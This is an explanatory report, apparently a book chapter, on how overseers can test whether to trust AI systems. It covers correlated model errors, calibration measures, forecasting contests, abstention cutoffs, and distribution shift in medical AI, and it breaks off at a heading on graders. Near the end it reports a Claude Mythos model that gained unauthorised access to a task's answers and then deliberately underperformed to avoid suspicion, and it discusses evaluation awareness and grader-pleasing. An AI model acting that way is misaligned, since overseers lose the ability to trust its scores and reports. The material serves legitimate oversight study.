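The evidence on human judges is mixed. When 12 experienced golfers putted at a target, the index ranked them roughly in order of accuracy (rank correlation 0.68), even though it was calculated without the target's location. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and the pilots' scores were unrelated to their flying experience.

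Many programs return exactly the same answer each time they are given the same scan, so their inconsistency is zero and the index is infinite. An assessor should instead alter details that shouldn't matter, such as by rotating the scan slightly or rewording the patient's notes, and measure how much the answer changes.

### Agreement between AI models

When no specialists are available, an overseer might ask several AI models and trust the answer they agree on. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 percent of questions, and an answer they agree on is right 94 percent of the time. If both are wrong on 12 percent of questions, an answer they agree on is right 86 percent of the time, which is only slightly better than one model alone.

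Real models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. People would probably also match more than a third of the time, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. It is more worrying for an overseer that the more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

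Shared mistakes also distort scores when one model grades another. If both give the same wrong answer, the grader marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that model graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own company.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

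The vote beat the average model, which scored about 75 percent, so voting would help an overseer who didn't know which model was best. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. With four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right on 98.7 percent of questions. At least one of the actual models was right on 98.4 percent, so this result doesn't support their inference that the models collectively know the answers.

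Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, averaging the predictions of three equally good forecasters reduces error only as much as averaging those of 1.2 independent ones. The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research. Part of the models' correlation is also unavoidable, because an event that surprises one well-informed forecaster usually surprises the others.

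Before relying on a second model to check the first, an assessor should find out how often it exposes the first one's errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a suitable measure. Among questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, it compares how often both give the same wrong answer with the rate expected by chance. This requires some questions with known answers, preferably similar to the ones the assessor cares about.

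Models can also agree with one another while disagreeing with specialists. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) found in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that automated graders built around experts' written standards matched experts' ratings of news sources much better than ordinary models did. Their company, Forum AI, develops such graders, so it has an interest in the result. Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement because it shows that at least one is wrong and that a person should look at the case.

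### Work that takes years to check

All these methods assume that people can at least form a sensible opinion about each case. That assumption is weakest for large, open-ended projects, such as choosing a laboratory's line of research for the next five years. *AI as Normal Technology* reported that leading agents also perform poorly on open-ended research problems. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on huge numbers of answers that a program checks automatically, as Lean does with proofs, but have no such program for research plans. Even excellent results in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that a system gives good advice on strategy.

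In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers how to test AI systems before handing them almost all the work of making later systems safe. Greenblatt assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming, in which a system behaves well during tests so that it can pursue other aims later. If they had not, good test results would be little evidence that the system could be trusted with that work.

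Greenblatt thinks the most thorough tests would use a comparable field that people can check. For example, developers could train a system on data that excludes physicists' extensive research on string theory, give it the field's early questions and see whether it makes sensible progress on its own. Setting this up would take a lot of work because it is hard to remove every trace of later results from the training data. Greenblatt also expects such fields to be less useful for testing strategic decisions.

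Unpublished research is another source of answers the system cannot have memorised. Greenblatt suggests using unpublished work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which study risks from AI and have kept some of their conceptual work private. Assessors could test whether a system reproduces or improves on the private findings. They would have to read its arguments as well as its conclusions, because a different and better answer would otherwise look like a failure.

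Developers can also give the system trial projects in the field where they want to use it, beginning with problems small enough for people to judge. Later trials can be quite long. If AI systems will work for five months at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial at that speed covers about four years of human work, and the real job is only five times longer.

Greenblatt proposes measuring how performance changes as checking gets harder. Developers could train one version of a system on feedback from reviewers who spend an hour on each report, and another on feedback from reviewers who spend a week. A separate team would then examine both versions' work much more thoroughly. If the version with hurried reviewers does far worse, it has probably learned to satisfy them without doing the work well, and the version with careful reviewers may have the same fault on projects that even they cannot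 judge. If the two do equally well, the quality of review seems to matter less, and there is more reason to expect good work where nobody can check it. By repeating this with different review times and project lengths, developers could extrapolate the trend to projects they cannot check.

Greenblatt doubts that the results will form a clean curve, and any such forecast assumes that the trend continues beyond the last measured point. He also concedes that human reviewers may judge philosophical and conceptual questions poorly however long they spend, so a system selected for their approval may learn to imitate their opinions. He acknowledges that checking a project that would take people several years may take many months or years, and that some actions, such as building a more powerful AI system or lobbying a government, are too risky or costly to try as a test. Greenblatt expects these tests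 to help developers improve their systems but not to provide a high level of assurance, and thinks the work would probably be "a huge mess" if developers had only a few months. If strategic decisions turn out to be the only thing developers cannot test, he suggests that people keep making those decisions for a while, even though this would slow the work.

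## Calibration: whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy

The system gave the patient with the small nodule a 90 percent probability of cancer. The hospital cannot determine whether that figure is reliable just by counting the system's right and wrong answers. If only 60 percent of the nodules the system rates at 90 percent are cancer, the patient and her doctor will overestimate the chance of cancer when they weigh the risks of a biopsy.

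Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated scan reader gives each nodule in a set a 90 percent chance of being cancer, about 90 percent of them are cancer. The same match holds at 20 percent and at every other figure it uses.

An assessor can check this with a reliability diagram. The assessor sorts old cases into groups by stated probability, often ten groups spanning ten percentage points each. Each group becomes a point on a graph, with its average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its cases that turned out to be cancer on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means cancer was less common in that group than the system predicted.

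Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into the average distance from the diagonal, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ|

Here *N* is the number of cases, *n*ₖ the number in group *k*, *f*ₖ the group's average stated probability and *o*ₖ the share in which the event happened. Suppose the system gives 800 patients an average cancer probability of 10 percent, and 12 percent of them have cancer. It gives another 200 an average of 90 percent, and 70 percent have cancer. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056. An assessor should look at the diagram as well, because the ECE looks small even though the system overstates the risk by 20 percentage points for the patients the hospital is most likely to biopsy.

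Small tests also make calibration look worse than it is. A perfectly calibrated system that always states 90 percent confidence would, by chance, average an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04 across tests of 30 cases each.

### Calibration without expertise

Suppose half of all nodules are smooth and half are spiky, and that 10 percent of the smooth ones and 50 percent of the spiky ones are cancer, so 30 percent are cancer overall. A constant forecaster gives every nodule a 30 percent chance of cancer. A careful forecaster gives smooth nodules 10 percent and spiky ones 50 percent. An exaggerating forecaster gives smooth nodules 0 percent and spiky ones 60 percent.

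The Brier score compares them by averaging the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

where *f*ᵢ is the probability given to patient *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if that patient has cancer and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The constant forecaster is off by 0.7 for the 30 percent of patients with cancer and by 0.3 for the rest, so the score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

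| Forecaster | Smooth nodules | Spiky nodules | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Careful | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.17 |
| Exaggerating | 0% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor decide which patients need a biopsy, because it lacks resolution, the ability to separate likely cases from unlikely ones. The exaggerating forecaster is miscalibrated on every nodule but still more accurate than the constant one. Perfect calibration is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for expertise.

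When every forecast within a group is the same, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

where *o* is the overall share of patients with cancer. The first sum measures miscalibration and the second measures resolution. The last term, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, measures how unpredictable the cases are for someone who knows only the overall rate. For the exaggerating forecaster, the formula gives 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.18. Because the last term depends on the cases, Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who judged the same ones. Where 1 percent of patients have cancer, anyone can score 0.0099 by always saying 1 percent.

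An overseer who has the exaggerating forecaster's record can correct its forecasts by reading 0 percent as 10 percent and 60 percent as 50 percent, which makes them as good as the careful forecaster's. No such correction helps the constant forecaster, so poor resolution is a more serious fault in a candidate expert than poor calibration.

Miscalibration does harm when nobody corrects it. If a missed cancer is as harmful as 20 false alarms, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. Someone who took the exaggerating forecaster's figures literally would never biopsy a smooth nodule. Per 1,000 patients, they would miss 50 cancers and cause 250 false alarms, for a loss equivalent to 1,250 false alarms. Someone who used the constant forecaster's 30 percent would biopsy everyone, for a loss of 700. So the exaggerating forecaster fails the condition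 of total trust despite its better Brier score.

### Weighting experts by their record

Risk analysts faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. Experts often disagreed widely when estimating, for example, the chance of a reactor accident. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in 1991, weights each expert by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers are known to the analyst but not to the experts.

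For each seed question, the expert usually gives three figures: one that the true value has a 5 percent chance of falling below, one with a 50 percent chance and one with a 95 percent chance. These figures divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth will fall into the bins 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

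calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ))

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s*ᵢ the share of true values that fell into bin *i*, *p*ᵢ the share that should have, and χ² a standard statistical distribution (with three degrees of freedom).

An expert could score well here by giving enormously wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For one question it is

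information = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢ is the fraction of all plausible values that bin *i* covers. The analyst averages this over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen minimum get no weight at all.

Suppose three doctors give a range for how much each of 20 past nodules grew in a year, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. To keep the arithmetic simple, they centre every range on 50. The minimum calibration score is 0.05.

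| | 5% to 95% range | Truth outside the range | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious doctor | 10 to 90 | 2 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Precise doctor | 40 to 60 | 4 of 20 | 0.62 | 1.15 | 95% |
| Rash doctor | 45 to 55 | 8 of 20 | 0.006 | 1.76 | 0% |

The cautious doctor's estimates are perfectly calibrated but, much like the constant forecaster's, give almost no information. The precise doctor is slightly overconfident but still gets nearly all the weight.

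An assessor could give an AI system the same seed questions as the doctors and compare their weights, provided the answers were not in the system's training data. The system and the doctors must all answer the same number of questions, because the calibration score depends on that number. If the system missed a fifth of the time, as the precise doctor did, but on 200 nodules instead of 20, its score would be 0.0005 instead of 0.62, because the larger test gives much stronger evidence that its ranges are too narrow.

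The seed questions also need to be unrelated to one another. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) warns that a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score because of a single anomaly that affects many questions. For example, if a faulty scanner had exaggerated the growth of half the nodules, a good doctor could get all of those questions wrong.

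*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weighting to groups of language models. Its advantage over simpler methods was clearest when some models were unreliable only in certain subjects, because the weights could vary by subject. Majority voting was competitive when all the models were strong but fragile when the group included poor ones. Unlike weighting by accuracy, Cooke's method also distinguished between models that were right equally often but gave the correct answer very different probabilities. A hospital with several models and a modest set of solved cases could use the same approach.

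### How well language models state their confidence

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. This second stage, called post-training, tends to make calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared both versions of six openly available models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, measuring confidence by the probabilities each model assigned to the answer letters. On average, the assistant versions in their usual chat format were more accurate than the base models (73 percent compared with 68 percent) but had a higher ECE (0.22 compared with 0.06). The worst, a small version of Google's Gemma 3, was right on 58 percent of questions and had an ECE of 0.42, the same as if it had claimed certainty on every question.

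One possible cause is the automated scoring used in post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite 2025 research by Leng and colleagues, who found that the models that do this scoring often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not the answers are correct.

People using a chatbot usually cannot see its internal probabilities, so they ask how sure it is. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the assistant versions for a percentage confidence in each of the four options in turn, the average ECE was 0.61. Only one option could be right, yet the models gave high confidence to wrong ones too, partly because the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer. When the same option appeared in the user's message instead, the stated percentage fell by 18 points on average, and the ECE fell by about as much. An overseer can do this without retraining the model, by asking it to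 rate an answer as if someone else had written it.

These six models are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so their error figures do not apply to those systems, but the difficulty of eliciting confidence seems to be general. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations in which models were systematically overconfident, prompt wording had large effects, and no way of asking worked best everywhere. An assessor therefore has to test a system's confidence with the prompt that staff will actually use.

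A model whose stated confidence is poorly calibrated may still have information about whether its answers are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple calculation on a model's internal activity gives a well-calibrated estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, but that the model's stated confidence is almost unrelated to this estimate. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate greatly reduced calibration error. This adjustment requires access to the model's internal activity, which a developer has but a hospital that only sends questions to a company's servers does not.

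Developers can also train models to state their confidence more accurately. Reinforcement learning, for example, rewards a model when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. But it can reward only figures the model already produces, and a model that always states 95 percent never produces a lower figure to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first training the model on examples with a better spread of confidence levels.

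Calibration can also differ between subjects or groups of users. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction training made models overconfident in languages with little available text, even though the training included none of those languages and did not improve the models' answers in them. A hospital that tested a system only in English could miss this overconfidence. An overall ECE can also hide such differences. If a system states 80 percent confidence for equal numbers of answers in two languages, and is right 95 percent of the time in one and 65 percent in the other, its overall ECE is zero. The assessor should draw a separate reliability diagram for each important group.

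### Forecasting contests between AI systems and people

Questions about future events test calibration and resolution together, and no system can have seen the answers in training. But a forecaster's score means little on its own. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so forecasters have to be compared with one another. The website Metaculus runs contests that make this comparison.

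One of them, the Metaculus Cup, is open to people and AI systems and has about fifty questions a season. An AI system from the London company Mantic beat 676 entrants to win the summer 2026 Cup, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article by an AI agent. Its headline calls the entrants "superforecasters", a term for people with exceptional forecasting records, but anyone could enter.

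With so few questions, luck can change the ranking quickly. On August 20, Mantic's system was fifth with 533 points, well behind another AI system with 661 (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In a separate Metaculus tournament that spring, Mantic's system had come 19th, behind all ten professional forecasters. It may have improved since, but winning one Cup is weak evidence that it forecasts better than the best people. The Cup results are stronger evidence that AI systems now compete near the top, since they held five of the first ten places in August.

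Metaculus's other contest, FutureEval, gives a better comparison because it compares teams and uses more questions. According to Metaculus's report on the spring 2026 round, 173 AI forecasting bots answered 297 questions on subjects such as company results, elections and science. Ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so that luck on the shared questions wouldn't affect the choice. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

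On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and the probability the Pros gave it. A score of zero means the bots and the Pros performed equally. If the bots gave 60 percent to an event that occurred and the Pros gave 66 percent, the bots score about −9.5.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
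|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports that if the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 94 percent of the time (*p* = 0.935). That does not show that they are equally good. Wilson's numbers imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 points on either side, so an overseer could accept the bot team with a non-inferiority margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 5.

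Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 summer bots did badly, scoring −12.08. An overseer who wants forecasts as good as the Pros' therefore has to find out which bots are good before averaging them.

Other comparisons suggest the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in its work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also cites the Pros' "large margin" over the bots at Metaculus, which the 2026 results no longer support. It correctly notes that Metaculus's questions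 are all short-term, and Eclibra adds that ForecastBench's longest question looks only a year ahead, so neither contest provides much evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

### Letting the system decline cases

A system's confidence is useful only if someone acts on it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it does. The simplest remedy is for the system to abstain on the cases it is least confident about and leave them to a person.

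Suppose the hospital sorts 1,000 old scans by the system's confidence in its own answer, and its specialists read the same scans.

| System's confidence | Scans | System right | Specialists right | System's accuracy if it declines all less confident cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 400 | 98% | 96% | 98.0% |
| 85 to 95% | 250 | 90% | 88% | 94.9% |
| 70 to 85% | 200 | 77% | 84% | 90.7% |
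| 50 to 70% | 150 | 60% | 72% | 86.1% |

The system's accuracy rises from 86.1 to 98 percent as it declines more scans, but at 98 percent it reads only 400 of the 1,000. A developer who reports accuracy after abstention should also report coverage, the share of scans the system reads.

To choose the cutoff, the overseer compares the system's accuracy with the specialists' accuracy on each group of scans, rather than with their overall accuracy of 88 percent, because the scans the system finds hard are often hard for people too. The system is more accurate than the specialists when its confidence is above 85 percent, and less accurate when its confidence is below that. If the specialists read the 350 scans below the cutoff, 89.3 percent of all the answers will be right, which is better than either could achieve alone. Having them read the next 250 scans as well would add work and produce five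 more errors.

A lower cutoff may be better because it saves specialists' time. Giving them the 150 least certain scans prevents 18 errors, or about one for every 8 readings. Giving them the next 200 prevents 14, or about one for every 14 readings. If the overseer thinks preventing an error is worth 10 readings, the cutoff should be 70 percent.

The cutoff depends more on resolution, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, than on calibration. Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time when it states 99 percent confidence, and 70 percent of the time when it states 95 percent. It is overconfident, but the hospital can still accept the 99 percent answers and send the 95 percent answers to a specialist. If the system stated the same confidence for every scan, the hospital couldn't use that confidence to decide which scans need a specialist.

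When some errors are worse than others, each kind of answer needs its own confidence cutoff. Here a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed cancer as a loss of 20. If a well-calibrated system is 95 percent sure that a nodule is cancer, acting on that answer carries an expected loss of 0.05. If it is 95 percent sure that a nodule is harmless, the expected loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1, and it would have to be 99.75 percent sure to bring that down to 0.05. By the rule of three, the hospital would need about 1,200 patients cleared at that level, with no cancer among them, to confirm that figure. Those patients must be different from the ones used to choose the cutoff, and the result will hold only for patients like them.

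## Performance on unfamiliar cases and outside the test

An AI system can do well in every test so far and then do badly in use, either because the cases differ from those in the test or because the system behaves differently when people are testing it. For the hospital's scan reader, the main risk is unfamiliar cases. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

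### When the cases change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a system and the cases it handles in use. A system trained on lung scans of older smokers might do worse on young adults, whose nodules are more often scars from old infections. Another hospital may see only patients whose family doctors already suspected disease. A new scanner may produce sharper images that make harmless nodules look spiky. Cases can also change over time at the same hospital, as in 2020, when many patients had lung shadows from COVID-19, which no earlier system had been trained on.

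Systems with identical test scores can perform very differently when conditions change. Suppose a hospital has one scanner in its cancer clinic and another in its general department, and uses the clinic's scanner for 90 percent of patients with cancer and 10 percent of those without. One model has learned to detect cancer from spiky edges, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent. Another has learned to detect it from the faint grain that the clinic's scanner leaves in every image, and its scores are the same. At a hospital with only one scanner, the second model will flag either everybody or nobody. More test cases from the original hospital would not have exposed this problem, because both models would score equally well on them.

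*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a pneumonia classifier from 2018 that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of features of the disease.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model in 2018 that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so random guessing gives 0.5.

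In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published an independent test of the model on about 38,500 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the gap, including the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order adds little. Another reason is that Epic had scored the model against labels that were not based on clinical criteria for sepsis.

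When Wong and colleagues measured the old model again at four US health systems, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so some hospitals got roughly the performance Epic had promised. A hospital could not have predicted from Epic's figures or Michigan's whether it would be one of them.

In 2022, Epic released a new version that can be adjusted to each hospital's records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits after all four systems had made that adjustment.

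| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results supported the company's claim. The new version still worked reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics or tests for infection. No single alert score suits all four systems. If Michigan used Emory's score of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 percent of cases, and if Emory used Michigan's 14, it would get many more false alarms.

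The last row matters because the study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. Epic advises ignoring the model's scores in that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases, so catching 60 percent of the rest means catching 42 percent of all cases. An overseer who read only the headline sensitivity would overestimate how many cases the model warns staff about.

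The way assessors count predictions can also make a system look better than it will seem on the ward. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but researchers commonly keep only each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated 31,951 hospital stays both by patient and by prediction. The AUROC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction, and the share of alerts that were right fell from 14.5 to 4 percent. Scoring by patient is reasonable if one early warning is enough to get someone treated, but for a nurse who has to answer each alert, the share that are right will be closer to 4 percent.

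### Retinal screening in Thailand

Google developed a system that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The system caught 97 percent of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74 percent for the programme's human graders. Its specificity was 96 percent, compared with 98 percent for the graders. However, the test included only images clear enough to grade.

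In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then watched nurses use the system at eleven Thai clinics. Many nurses took the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly. The system rejected 21 percent of the 1,838 images from the first six months as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections delayed the rest, and some patients whose eyes might have been healthy had to travel to a specialist on another day.

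The 2019 results aren't enough to determine how much this matters. Suppose the system cannot grade the photographs of 21 percent of patients with the disease and 21 percent of those without it, and does as well as before on everyone else. If the clinic sends all the ungraded patients home, it catches 77 percent of cases instead of 97. If it refers them all to specialists, it catches nearly 98 percent of cases but clears only 76 percent of healthy patients, and the specialists have to see the other 24 percent.

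*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 Thai patents between December 2018 and March 2020 and counted ungradable images as a reason for referral. Google's system was 94.7 percent accurate for sight-threatening disease, with regional specialists checking every image as a safeguard, so it could evidently read eye images in real clinics. The earlier test had left out the lighting, the internet connection and the patient's journey. An assessor should therefore count every patient who arrives and record what happens to those who get no answer from the system.

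### Problems that only look familiar

Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that experts are especially prone to error when a problem shares the vocabulary and surface pattern of their own field but has different causes. Their skill at recognising patterns leads them to a confident answer. Because nothing feels unfamiliar, they have no reason to check it, whereas a novice might be more cautious.

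A chest CT scan, for example, often includes part of the thyroid gland in the neck. A lump there is also called a "nodule" and has a size and an edge, but the rules for judging lung nodules do not apply to it. A system that applied them anyway might express as much confidence as it does about lung nodules.

Mars extends the idea to AI systems that route each question to one of several specialised models. Such a system can pick the wrong specialist because the question resembles that specialist's usual work, or it may have no suitable specialist. Mars suggests consulting several specialists and treating disagreement as a warning, but this will miss errors that the models share, and language models often share errors.

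The paper presents no experiments. Its boldest prediction, that experts will do worse than novices on such problems, goes further than some of the evidence it draws on. Tetlock, for example, found only that political experts did no better than newspaper readers. The practical advice does not depend on the prediction, because confident errors on look-alike cases do harm whether or not a novice would have avoided them.

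Recent language models seem to lose some of their skill when a task departs from the kind they handle best. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could do, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. These observations cover one model, which Anthropic has since replaced, and METR did not report how often human researchers make the same mistakes.

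### Testing for unfamiliar cases

The easiest precaution is to choose test cases by date. If an assessor divides five years of scans at random, the developer's training data and the test will contain the same scanners and seasons, and perhaps the same patients. Testing only on scans made after the last one in the training data shows whether the system still performs well when at least some conditions have changed.

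The assessor also needs cases from hospitals that contributed no training data, and should report the results for each hospital separately, because an average can hide a failure at one of them.

Within a hospital, the assessor should break the results down by age, sex, scanner and any condition that might confuse the system. These groups are small, so even a good result is limited evidence. If only 12 of the cancers are in patients with scarred lungs and the system catches all 12, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its miss rate for such patients is still 22 percent. Wong and colleagues compared the sepsis model's performance across groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that it was closely associated with how common sepsis was in each group. A difference between groups may therefore be caused by something other than the characteristic that defines them.

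An ordinary sample will include few rare conditions, so the assessor has to add cases such as blurred scans, metal implants, missing lobes, and two diseases at once. The overall average should exclude the scores on these cases, because it would otherwise depend on how many the assessor included. Specialists should read these cases too, as with the altered exam questions.

The next step is local validation, which tests the system on the hospital's own patients, with its own equipment and staff. Alon Bergman, a senior fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, calls this "nonnegotiable" in an interview with Penn LDI, a lesson he draws from the first Epic model. The hospital can run the system without showing its answers to staff, then compare those answers with what happened to the patients.

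A small local test can be useful. Suppose 1,200 patients include 60 with cancer, and the system catches 54 of them. Its sensitivity is 90 percent, with a confidence interval of roughly 82 to 98. A test of this size would reveal a large drop in performance like the one at Michigan, but it could not distinguish a sensitivity of 90 percent from one of 85.

The last check is whether the system recognises cases outside its validated scope, meaning the tasks, cases and conditions for which the evidence supports deference. The system's stated confidence is a poor guide here, because its calibration was also measured on familiar cases. The assessor can add children's scans, scans of other organs and scans from unapproved machines to the test, and count how often the system declines them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are out of scope, and the system declines 18 of them, along with 49 of the 980 it should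 have read. Specialists then get 67 extra scans, and the system reads two that it should have declined.

A simple program can often screen out unsuitable cases better than the AI system. Scan files normally record the patient's age and the scanner's model, and a rule that blocks patients under 18 will work however confident the system is. The rule cannot detect an unusual disease, so the hospital still needs the harder test for that.

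### Systems that respond to being tested

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and much less on the road. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a machine-learning system can learn similar behaviour if its training rewards acting differently in different settings.

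Test prompts may be unusually tidy, describe a far-fetched dilemma or mention a scoring script, and a language model trained on text about AI evaluations can recognise these signs. Researchers call this test awareness or evaluation awareness. It is harmless if the model behaves as it would have otherwise.

Competence tests for people rely on the candidate trying to do well and not deceiving the examiner. Medical students want to pass, so a board can treat a failed exam as a sign of ignorance. A language model might underperform deliberately. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers and then submitted a worse solution than it could have, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An assessor who trusted that score would have misjudged both the model's ability and its honesty.

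A more common worry is grader-pleasing, in which a model learns to work out what its grader rewards and supply that, instead of learning the task the developers intended. This can happen because developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. While the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that has learned the task and one that has learned to please the grader behave identically, so no score can distinguish them. They behave differently when the grader is wrong or absent, which is often when an overseer most wants to defer to the model.

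### Changing what a model believes about its grader

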